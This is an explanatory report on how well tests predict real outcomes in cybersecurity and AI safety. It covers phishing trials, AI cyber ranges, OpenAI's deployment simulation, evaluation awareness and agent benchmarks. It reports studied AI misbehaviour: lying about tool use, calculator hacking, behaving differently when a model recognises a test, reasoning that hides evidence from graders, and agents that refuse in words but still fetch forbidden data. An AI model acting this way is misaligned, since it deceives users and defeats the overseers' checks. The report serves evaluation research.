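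Antivirus companies already have access to real computers. Microsoft, for example, says Defender scans more than a billion devices a month. A company with that access can train on recent field traces, run its whole chain of filters in order and count what gets past each one, and measure precision with malware as common as it is on those computers. Even a few field traces are useful. When Kaya and colleagues had very few, a detector trained first on sandbox traces and then on the field traces caught 3 to 5 percentage points more malware than one trained on the field traces alone.

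Companies can't immediately measure how much malware their detectors miss, because someone first has to identify the missed programs as malicious. Antivirus engines' classifications can take about a year to stabilize. Early measurements from real computers may therefore count some missed malware as harmless programs that the detector correctly left alone.

Outsiders could check more of this without seeing customers' data. Kaya and colleagues offer to run other researchers' detectors on their field traces and return the scores. They suggest that antivirus companies do the same. All the scores on their website are their own and date from March 2025.

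## Cyber defence exercises compared with real attacks

An organisation's defences depend on people as well as malware detectors. Security staff have to interpret alarms and shut intruders out, and everyone else has to avoid letting them in. Organisations test these people with exercises. The evidence on whether exercises predict performance in real attacks is more indirect than the equivalent evidence for robots. Researchers can give a robot the same task in a simulator and in a laboratory, but they can't put a security team through the same attack once as an exercise and once for real.

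### The main kinds of exercise

In a **live-fire exercise**, a red team attacks a practice network and one or more blue teams defend it. A NATO cyber defence centre in Tallinn runs one called Locked Shields, which had over 2,000 participants in 2021, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Opportunities and Challenges of Military Cyber Exercises*. After three days, the organisers name a winning blue team, whose score should reflect how well it defended its systems.

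A red team can also attack an organisation's own systems, with permission. *SoK* (2020), a survey of software that imitates attackers, describes the aim as finding weak points in the organisation's systems, applications and users. Such a test can prove that a way in exists, but it doesn't estimate how often real attackers would find it.

In **simulated phishing**, an organisation sends its staff harmless copies of the emails that criminals use to steal passwords or install malware. The share of recipients who click the link should indicate how easily a real email would fool them.

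Many exercises take place on a cyber range. Sweden's defence research agency has used its range, Crate, for exercises since 2008. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) explains that Crate's operators can save the state of a whole network and restore it later. They can therefore give different teams or programs the same starting point and measure what each can do on that network.

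### How exercises differ from attacks

Blue teams in a live-fire exercise know that an attack is coming and that an odd login is probably the red team's work. On an ordinary day, the same login would probably come from a colleague on holiday. Advance notice therefore makes defenders look better at detecting attacks than they are. An organisation can reduce this bias in a red-team test by telling only a few managers about the test.

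Exercises also end on a set date. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, military exercises rarely last more than a few days, though some American ones run for weeks. Real campaigns can last years, and an intruder may install a backdoor and not use it for months. A short exercise overstates security because defenders don't have to stay alert for months and attackers have less time to prepare. But organisers often pack several destructive attacks into those few days. A team that can't keep up with them might still cope with a single intruder, so the exercise can also understate security.

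Rules that bar some targets usually make an organisation look safer. A hospital might forbid a red team from touching equipment that keeps patients alive, but a criminal could attack it. A cyber range has no real patients to protect, but the red team can still attack only what the organisers built.

Scoring can bias the result in either direction because it rewards what organisers can count. Early versions of Locked Shields gave extra points for cooperation between teams, but the organisers struggled to measure cooperation and to reconcile it with a competition. When cooperation is poorly measured, a team may score too well if it keeps a useful warning to itself, or too badly if it spends time helping others.

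The attackers in an exercise usually follow a plan. In *R-EACTR*, Dobson, Podnar and colleagues (2017) describe designing exercises for the US military by scripting the possible interactions in advance and having a controller introduce events from a master list. Real attackers can abandon a plan that isn't working, so a fixed script tends to overstate security. But a script tends to understate security if it gives the red team access that a real attacker would have failed to gain.

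Other flaws put defenders at a disadvantage. A review of one large exercise noted that some of the tools differed from those the team would use in real operations. A participant in a smaller exercise complained that the contact with outside organisations was unrealistic. Dobson and colleagues used such feedback to make later exercises more realistic, as far as cost allowed. This probably improves training, but participants can find an exercise convincing even if its results are a poor guide to how they would handle a real attack.

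### The Lore study

Lore is a program that attacks networks automatically, using machine learning and simple rules. *Evaluation of a Red Team Automation Tool in Live Cyber Defence Exercises* (Holm and Reuben, 2024) compared Lore with human red teams in two live-fire exercises with 72 security analysts. The researchers asked the analysts for their impressions of the attacks and checked their incident reports against what the attackers had actually done. They tested ten hypotheses about differences between Lore and the human attackers and found no statistically significant differences.

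This is useful for organisers, because a program can repeat an attack more cheaply than a human team. But the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the attacks were equivalent. If each of 72 analysts judged once whether an attack was automated, at least 45 would have to be right to rule out chance at the usual 5% level. Even if analysts could tell the difference 60% of the time, a study of that size would probably find no significant result.

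More importantly, both attackers were part of an exercise. The study gives some evidence that Lore can stand in for a human red team, but it doesn't test whether either resembles a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

### Phishing training in the laboratory and at work

The evidence on simulated phishing is much stronger. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses an eight-month randomised trial in 2023 with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system. The employees started in five groups of about 3,950, and each employee got one simulated phishing email a month. Those who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page or, in the control group, an error message that didn't mention phishing.

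The trained groups clicked on about 12% of the emails and the control group on about 14%, a difference of 1.7 percentage points before rounding. The choice of email mattered far more:

| Subject of the email | Control group that clicked | Trained groups that clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
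| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

A company that sent the vacation email in January and the password email in December could see its click rate fall from 31% to 2% even if its staff learned nothing. A control group that gets the same emails at the same time corrects for this case-mix error. Ho and colleagues point out that some earlier studies reported falling click rates without a control group.

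Even the real improvement might do little to keep an attacker out. If one click is enough and employees' clicks are independent, an attacker who writes to 30 people has about a 99% chance of success at a click rate of 14% and a 98% chance at 12%. A single round of emails also makes staff look harder to fool than they are. Just under 10% of employees clicked in the first month, but 56% had clicked at least once by the eighth.

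Earlier laboratory studies had more encouraging results, but their volunteers often spent several minutes on the training, and 15 minutes in one study. At the hospital, over half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. The laboratory studies measured how well training works for people who pay attention to it, and most of the hospital's employees did not pay attention.

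Employees who completed an interactive training session had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who started one but didn't finish. More careful people may have been more likely to finish. Ho and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the difference, because people who finished a static training page showed no such benefit. But answering every question in an interactive exercise takes more effort than clicking a button at the end of a page, so finishing the exercise may select more strongly for careful people.

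Other field trials also found little or no benefit from the training. Ho and colleagues cite a 15-month trial of 14,000 employees at another organisation, in which trained employees clicked more often than the control group. Another randomised trial found no significant difference over three rounds of emails. A later one found a small benefit, but emails that only warned staff about the consequences of failing worked just as well. The hospital's compulsory annual security course didn't seem to help either, since employees who had taken it recently clicked about as often as those who had taken it long before.

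### Clicks and break-ins

These trials show that training helps less at work than laboratory studies suggested. The hospital's phishing emails were also a test, so the trials don't measure how often real phishing would succeed.

Some features of that test overstated the danger. The hospital configured its email system to let the simulated messages through. In each of two months, staff set this up incorrectly for one of the control subgroups, and the system quarantined nearly all of that subgroup's messages. The click rate therefore describes what employees do with emails that have got past the filters. A click also doesn't always lead to a break-in, since the employee may stop before entering a password. And the researchers didn't study whether employees reported the emails, although reports can help an organisation block an attack quickly.

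Other features of the test probably made the danger look smaller than it was. Employees knew that the hospital ran such tests, though not when. The emails came from a security company's library of templates, whereas a determined attacker can mention a real project or manager.

One study that Ho and colleagues mention did use real incidents. Among 7,089 organisations in Korea, those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. Counting incidents is closer to measuring the outcome that matters, but the amount of training wasn't assigned at random. Organisations that train their staff more may also install updates sooner or buy better software.

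Red-team findings are hard to compare with later breaches because an organisation that takes a test seriously repairs the weaknesses it reveals. A later attacker then has to get in some other way, even if every finding was correct. Breaches are also rare in any one organisation, so a fair comparison would have to cover many organisations and record which weaknesses they left unrepaired, information that few of them would want to publish.

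### AI attackers on ranges without defenders

The exercises discussed so far test defenders. When a range tests an attacker instead, leaving out the defenders makes the attacker look more dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, has built two such ranges. One, *The Last Ones*, simulates a company network that an attacker can take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this.

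In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model was the first to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version did so in 6 of 10 attempts and completed the second range, *Cooling Tower*, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could be due to chance, but the results show that the model can complete both attacks.

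The ranges had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. It also started with access to the network, so it didn't have to break in. AISI therefore concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, and said it couldn't be sure whether it could attack well-defended ones.

Even a low risk of detection at each step could greatly reduce a model's success rate over 32 steps. Suppose a model succeeds in 60% of attempts when nobody is watching. If a defender has an independent chance *d* of noticing the model and shutting it out at each step, the success rate falls to 0.6 × (1 − *d*)³².

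| Chance of being shut out at each step | Chance of avoiding this for 32 steps | Overall success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 60% |
| 2% | 52% | 31% |
| 5% | 19% | 12% |
| 10% | 3% | 2% |

A real attacker could lower *d* by working more quietly, and an alert protects nobody unless someone acts on it in time. AISI's results probably also understate what models can do, because it stopped each attempt after 100 million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes, and expected a larger budget to improve the results.

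### Tests with some defences

Some later tests included defences. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes a test in which AI models, starting with an ordinary researcher's access, attacked a copy of the institute's own research platform that had the same detection systems as the original. For less than £150, one model found a five-step route to other users' data. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced one flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to obtain other accounts' credentials.

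This is a reason not to assume that any defence would have stopped the models on the ranges. But AISI was looking for flaws to fix and describes no attempt by staff to shut the agent out during the attack. The exercise therefore gives some evidence about detection but almost none about response.

*AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes eight ranges with 156 internal machines. Some of the ranges had antivirus software or honeypots (decoys that reveal an intruder who touches them). The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 running in its coding tool Codex, completed 31.7% of the tasks that involved spreading through a network after the first break-in. The AI systems sometimes altered their attacks to get past defences, but they also triggered honeypots and left warning signs. Since only some of the ranges had defences, the 31.7% doesn't show how much those defences helped.

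Newer models have improved much more at attacking than at hiding. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI on the tests, compares that model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Average success rose from 94% to 100% in simulated network attacks and from 85% to 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only from 51% to 52% in evasion. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 harder challenges that used real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular reports no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. One of its successes, against a web browser, depended on the testers switching off a protection that ordinary users have.

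AISI said in May that it was adding active defences to its ranges. In July, it still described the ranges as lacking defenders, defensive software and penalties for triggering alerts. That month, agents on one of its ranges acted outside the simulated network, on the live internet. As of 25 November 2026, AISI had not announced results from a range with live defenders in the title of any post on its blog.

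## Forecasting a chatbot's misbehaviour before release

AISI's ranges measure what a model can do when someone tells it to attack a network. A chatbot's developer also needs to know how often the model will misbehave, for instance by inventing a fact or helping with a crime, when ordinary people use it. In a study OpenAI released in June 2026, Williams and colleagues tried to forecast these rates for new versions of ChatGPT, then compared the forecasts with what the models did in use.

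OpenAI already had a test set called Challenging Prompts, made up only of real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Failures are therefore far more common in the test than in deployment. GPT-5.4 failed on 21% of the harassment prompts, but it produced harassing content in only about 0.06% of its replies to real users. Treating the test score as a deployment rate would have overestimated the problem more than 300-fold. The scores are more useful for comparing one model with the next.

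### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues start from ordinary conversations instead. Their method, **deployment simulation**, has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
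4. Fix a grading instruction for each kind of misbehaviour and have another model, GPT-5 Thinking, apply it to every reply. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

The simulation has nearly the same mix of cases as deployment if people use the new model much as they used the old one. Real users also wrote the messages, so the messages give the model few hints that it is being tested.

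Each simulation covers a single reply, so it can't show what would have happened next if the new answer had led the user to ask something different. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

The main trial concerned GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI released in March 2026. The researchers had it answer messages people had sent to its predecessor, GPT-5.2, and used the answers to forecast how often it would show each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were mostly disallowed content, such as hate or help with violence, and the other nine were mostly forms of deception or evasion, such as lying about using a tool. The researchers also made forecasts in hindsight for two earlier releases. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four models, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4.

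### How close the forecasts came

These are eight of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | Observed in GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed in GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
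| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple and that needless requests for confirmation would become much rarer. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. If the true rate were 10, a forecast of either 15 or 6.7 would be off by that factor.

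The forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by more than a factor of two in five of the 20 categories. It was too low in all five, which made the model look safer than it was.

A release decision may only require knowing whether a problem will get better or worse. Across three releases, Challenging Prompts covered 13 cases in which the real rate of some type of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

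Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts concerned extremism. No model failed on those prompts, so the test couldn't detect any change, even the roughly 18-fold rise in the real rate between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. When the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was right in only 8 of 14 cases and Challenging Prompts in 9. The simulation's advantage is plausible for large changes, but it depends on few cases, and much of it comes from the extremism prompts.

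### Compared with assuming no change

Over 60 forecasts, the correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that each rate would be the same as for GPT-5.2.

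The researchers had planned a stricter comparison with this no-change forecast. If *p* is the forecast rate and *q* the observed rate, they scored each forecast by its average loss per reply:

loss = −[*q* ln *p* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*)]

The loss is lowest when *p* equals *q* and grows as the forecast makes the observed count more surprising. The simulation had a lower loss than the no-change forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. Its better forecasts on lies about tools roughly offset its worse ones on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining difference.

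At one stage the simulation seemed slightly more accurate than the no-change forecast. The researchers had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of about 268, which made the no-change forecast look much worse than it was. They found the mistake after seeing the results, corrected it and published both versions.

A no-change forecast can't be used to detect that a new model is worse, though, and detecting this is the main purpose of a test before release. The simulation was more accurate than the no-change forecast in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5. But a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change that much, so it can't use the simulation only where it works best.

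The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release, but these did not significantly beat either the no-change forecast or one based on Challenging Prompts. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The main figures come from this second set. The researchers couldn't have fitted these forecasts to the results, but they came too late for OpenAI to use in deciding whether to release GPT-5.4.

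### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people's conversations have changed (case mix) or because the simulated system doesn't behave like the real one (fidelity). To separate these causes, the researchers reran GPT-5.4 in simulation on conversations from its own deployment. Any difference between the simulated and original replies had to come from the environment or from chance.

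Suppose GPT-5.4 misbehaves in 20 of every 100,000 real replies. When it replays its own conversations, the rate is 10, and when it replays GPT-5.2's conversations, the rate is 15. The simulated environment halves the rate, while using the older conversations raises it by a factor of 1.5. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 15 is too low by a factor of only 1.33. A forecast can therefore be close to the real rate even when the simulation is unrealistic.

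In the real data, the environment caused more of the largest errors than the change in conversations did. With a perfectly faithful environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues mainly blame the software that generated the simulated replies, which differed from the software that serves ChatGPT's users. They say they have since fixed this.

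That is encouraging, because a developer can repair its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were similar products only a few months apart. If a new model could do something its predecessor couldn't, people's requests might change much more.

Rates also varied within a single deployment, and for the median category they varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. OpenAI had adjusted its instructions to the models during those weeks, so users' behaviour may not fully explain the variation. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

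### Calculator hacking

The simulation's greatest success and greatest failure both involved **calculator hacking**, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams, Raymond and Carroll (2025), in *Sidestepping evaluation awareness and anticipating misalignment with production evaluations*, traced it to a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. Calculator hacking accounted for most of GPT-5.1's deceptive behaviour after release.

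The researchers later replayed old GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1, and their automated search found the habit. OpenAI could therefore have discovered it before release, even though no one had written a test for it and GPT-5 didn't have it. This is an advantage over a fixed test set, but the evidence for it is one fairly common behaviour that the researchers already knew about.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies and later observed 35.2, about 21 times as many. The forecast implied a sharp fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11, but the rate more than tripled. If OpenAI had set a limit of 10 per 100,000, the model would have appeared 8.3 below it in the simulation but been 25.2 above it in use. They attribute most of this error to the environment too, and accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

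The automated search found no new kinds of misbehaviour in 700,000 of GPT-5.4's real conversations. The researchers calculated that this probably ruled out any new kind that occurred in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies, because at that rate they would expect about 20 examples and would almost certainly have at least 10. But the calculation assumes that the search never misses a behaviour with 10 or more examples, which the study did not establish.

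### Whether a model can recognise a test

**Evaluation awareness** is a model's recognition, stated or detectable, that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured it in three ways. They showed complete GPT-5.2 transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's **chain of thought**, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that its alignment was being tested, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Finally, they searched for **metagaming**, a broader category of reasoning about how someone might grade, reward or monitor the model.

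| Source of transcripts | Detector called it a test | Reasoning mentioned an alignment test | Reasoning showed metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the grader) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
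| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.5% | 0% | 16.9% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA | 98.9% | 0% | 0.8% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. Its mistakes on real conversations often involved people trying out ChatGPT's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

The detector's near-perfect score shows that traditional tests look different from real use. It doesn't show that GPT-5.2 detected the difference while working, because the detector was given the finished transcript and was asked directly about it. The score also doesn't show that GPT-5.2 behaved differently.

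How often the model said it was being tested is closer to what an evaluator wants to know, but this depended heavily on the test. Nearly all of the 26.8% came from one of the 15 tests for scheming, in which GPT-5.2 had a chance to sabotage a safety evaluation. It mentioned being tested in 44% of those trials, but never did in eight of the other tests.

The researchers also had a model judge how strongly metagaming influenced GPT-5.2's decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 0.08 for real conversations, 50.5 for the scheming tests and 72.7 for the reward-hacking tests. These scores suggest that the reasoning affected its decisions, but a model's written reasons may not be its real ones. To test whether they are, researchers have to change the model's awareness and see whether its behaviour changes.

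### Whether awareness changes the result

Editing a model's chain of thought can show whether thoughts about being tested affect its behaviour. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues did this in 2025 and found that inserting or removing such thoughts changed how often models took covert actions. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports the same causal effect for OpenAI's o3, which sometimes wrote remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment".

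Another way is **steering**, in which researchers strengthen or weaken a pattern in the model's internal activity. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes how Anthropic used it on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed patterns associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more. This suggests that the unaltered model probably behaved well partly because it suspected the situation wasn't real.

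But *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) warns that the same internal pattern may affect both a model's awareness of being tested and its refusals. Steering might then make the model refuse less by weakening its refusals directly rather than by reducing its awareness. In that study, researchers partly restored a model's refusals while still suppressing its mentions of being tested, so at least some of the drop in refusals can be separated from stated awareness.

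Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts two studies from the same year. Aranguri and Bloom found that when Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, stated that it was being tested, this made it refuse more often on the FORTRESS safety benchmark. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff found only a limited effect on several open-weight models, even when they inserted thoughts about being tested. Both findings could be right, because the studies used different models and benchmarks.

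Awareness of being tested can make a model look either safer or less safe. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* points out that a model may help with a harmful request more readily if it concludes that nothing real will happen. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B complied with FORTRESS requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated them as a test of ability than when it treated them as a test of safety. An evaluator therefore can't correct for awareness by adding a fixed amount to the measured failure rate.

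A model can also treat tests differently without mentioning them. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add type hints, which are harmless annotations in computer code, more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then removed every detected mention of testing from the models' reasoning. One model still used the hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and a smaller model used them 65 points more often.

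For this reason, the low rate of such mentions in deployment simulation is only modest evidence that the model mistook the simulated conversations for real ones. The detector's almost equal scores for simulated and real conversations are more reassuring, since they don't depend on what the model wrote. But they measure only what one model could detect. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring awareness in open models and found that the results were barely correlated.

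The problem has grown as models have improved. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3's mentions of alignment tests rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples during training that was meant to improve its abilities and included no alignment tests. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* gives a rate of 10 to 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in behavioural audits, compared with 1 to 3% for earlier models.

In September 2026, the testing organisation Apollo Research found signs of awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples at high reasoning effort, Forkast reports. Apollo therefore concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence, according to Transformer. This goes further than saying the rates need adjusting, because nobody knows by how much.

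### Simulating the tools as well

A conversation in which an agent edits files and sends network requests is harder to replay than an ordinary chat. The files may have changed since the original conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the tools' responses.

The researchers used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff worked with Codex. The original agent was GPT-5.4, and the new one was GPT-5.5. At first the simulated responses weren't convincing. When a detector compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same session, it picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. They then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.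 The figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

The detector and the simulator both used GPT-5.4, so they may have shared blind spots. A convincing session can also still produce the wrong rate of misbehaviour, for example if the simulator leaves out rare tool errors that lead an agent to cheat. OpenAI tested the method more directly by replaying GPT-5.4's sessions with GPT-5.4 itself, and says the resulting rates of misbehaviour were "just about, within error bars" of the real ones. This supports the method for the same model, but a different model may take a different path through the task, which makes the original session less useful to the simulator.

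OpenAI has continued to use deployment simulation. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Staff who build AI models may set different tasks from customers, so the ratio could differ outside the company.

### A version for outsiders

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried a substitute, WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. They had three models each answer 100,000 of these chats. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time.

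That is better than chance but a weak basis for choosing between two models. The average also hides a large difference between kinds of misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) ran a similar test with five models in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* Errors were about 37 times as large for six categories linked to tools and long tasks as for the rest. This isn't surprising, since about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

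Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. In Sheahan and Carroll's test, hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deception and similar categories only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But for concealed uncertainty, where the reasoning may show doubts that the answer leaves out, the error roughly tripled.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment with invented scenarios, and the WildChat and Petri rankings of those 11 were almost the same. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether this is because everyday conversations reveal something about dangerous behaviour or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects ordinary faults, such as inventing facts.

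### Rare harms, new abilities and faulty graders

Replaying ordinary conversations is a poor way to find rare catastrophic failures. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. Evaluators can sample dangerous situations more heavily and correct for that afterwards, but only if they have some idea which situations are dangerous.

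Old conversations may also contain no situations in which a chatbot would use a new ability. If OpenAI gave ChatGPT control of users' bank accounts for the first time, few earlier users would have asked it to move money. The simulation would then give almost no information about mistaken transfers, no matter how many conversations OpenAI replayed.

Agreement between forecast and outcome also doesn't show that the graders are right, because the same graders produce both numbers. Suppose a model fabricates facts in 400 of every 100,000 replies, both in the simulation and in use, and the graders catch half. The forecast and the observed rate will both be 200 per 100,000, so they will match even though each is half the true rate. Someone has to check the graders separately. Williams and colleagues say OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier reports.

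Deception graders often rely on the chain of thought being honest, an assumption that may be getting less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning. Some of the drop in flags between those models could therefore be due to graders seeing less evidence, rather than to better behaviour.

OpenAI was studying its own product with its own data, models and graders. The researchers published results that were unfavourable to their method, and registering the forecasts made it harder to hide a failure. But outsiders can't check the incident counts because they aren't allowed to read the conversations. The study also left out business customers, developers who build on OpenAI's models, people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, Temporary Chats, and conversations with attached files. The rates of misbehaviour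 might be quite different in these cases.

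## AI agents in benchmarks and on live systems

An **AI agent** is a model that acts through tools, such as a database, an email account or a web browser. A program called a **scaffold** passes information to the model, carries out its commands and returns the results, repeating this until the task is finished. A chat test usually scores a single reply, but an agent test also has to track the agent's actions, which the final reply may not mention, and the **state**, meaning everything the agent has changed so far, such as which emails it has sent. An agent may take dozens of steps, and each one affects what it sees next.

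This makes an agent test hard to build. If the tools are unconvincing copies, the agent may behave differently than it would in deployment. If they are real, its mistakes can harm people outside the test, as happened several times in 2026.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

In *Mind the GAP* (February 2026), Cartagena and Teixeira tested whether models that refuse a request in words also refrain from carrying it out. They gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each field had seven scenarios with a request for data that the agent wasn't allowed to retrieve, such as patients' records. Five of the requests used a known trick for getting around safety training, and two were direct.

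The researchers also varied the agent's standing instructions. One version was neutral, one told the agent to check that each action was authorised, and one encouraged it to use its tools freely. The table shows how often each model tried to retrieve forbidden data.

| Model | Told to check authorisation | Neutral | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5% | 20% | 26% |
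| GPT-5.2 | 27% | 69% | 84% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36% | 70% | 75% |
| GLM-4.7 | 40% | 77% | 85% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 43% | 67% | 76% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 62% | 79% | 50% |

When GPT-5.2 was encouraged to use tools, its final reply was a refusal in 266 of about 750 runs, but in 211 of those (79%) it had also made a forbidden call. A test based only on final replies would have counted about 35% of the runs as safe. The model both refused and left the data alone in only about 7% of runs. At the other extreme, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a forbidden call in 1% of its refusals when told to check authorisation. Even with that instruction, the six models together refused but also made a forbidden call in 219 runs, or about 5%.

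The researchers scored each model's last reply, which came after its tool calls, so a model may have fetched the data, detected the problem and then withheld it. They didn't count replies containing the planted personal data as refusals, so none of the 219 replies contained it. Cartagena and Teixeira argue that retrieving the data is itself the violation. That seems right for medical records, though passing the data on would be worse.

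The simulated tools also returned any data requested, regardless of who requested it, whereas a hospital's database might have blocked the request. When the researchers added software that blocked forbidden calls, the models attempted those calls about as often as before, but less personal data appeared in their replies. The table therefore shows rates of attempts, and a real system with good access controls would leak less.

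Comparisons between the models also need care. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used no tools in 74% of its neutral runs, and an agent that makes no tool calls can't make a forbidden one. Among neutral runs with at least one tool call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. But leaving out the runs without tool calls is unfair to a model that used no tools because it recognised a forbidden request. DeepSeek scored better when encouraged to use tools, mostly because it used them less, which Cartagena and Teixeira can't explain.

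### Routine tasks with no attacker

Agents also mishandle data when nobody is trying to trick them. In June 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea published a joint test of three unnamed models on 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming new employees, handling a refund and booking a flight. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes how each task exposed the agent to sensitive information. The files for new employees, for example, contained their predecessors' passwords and health details.

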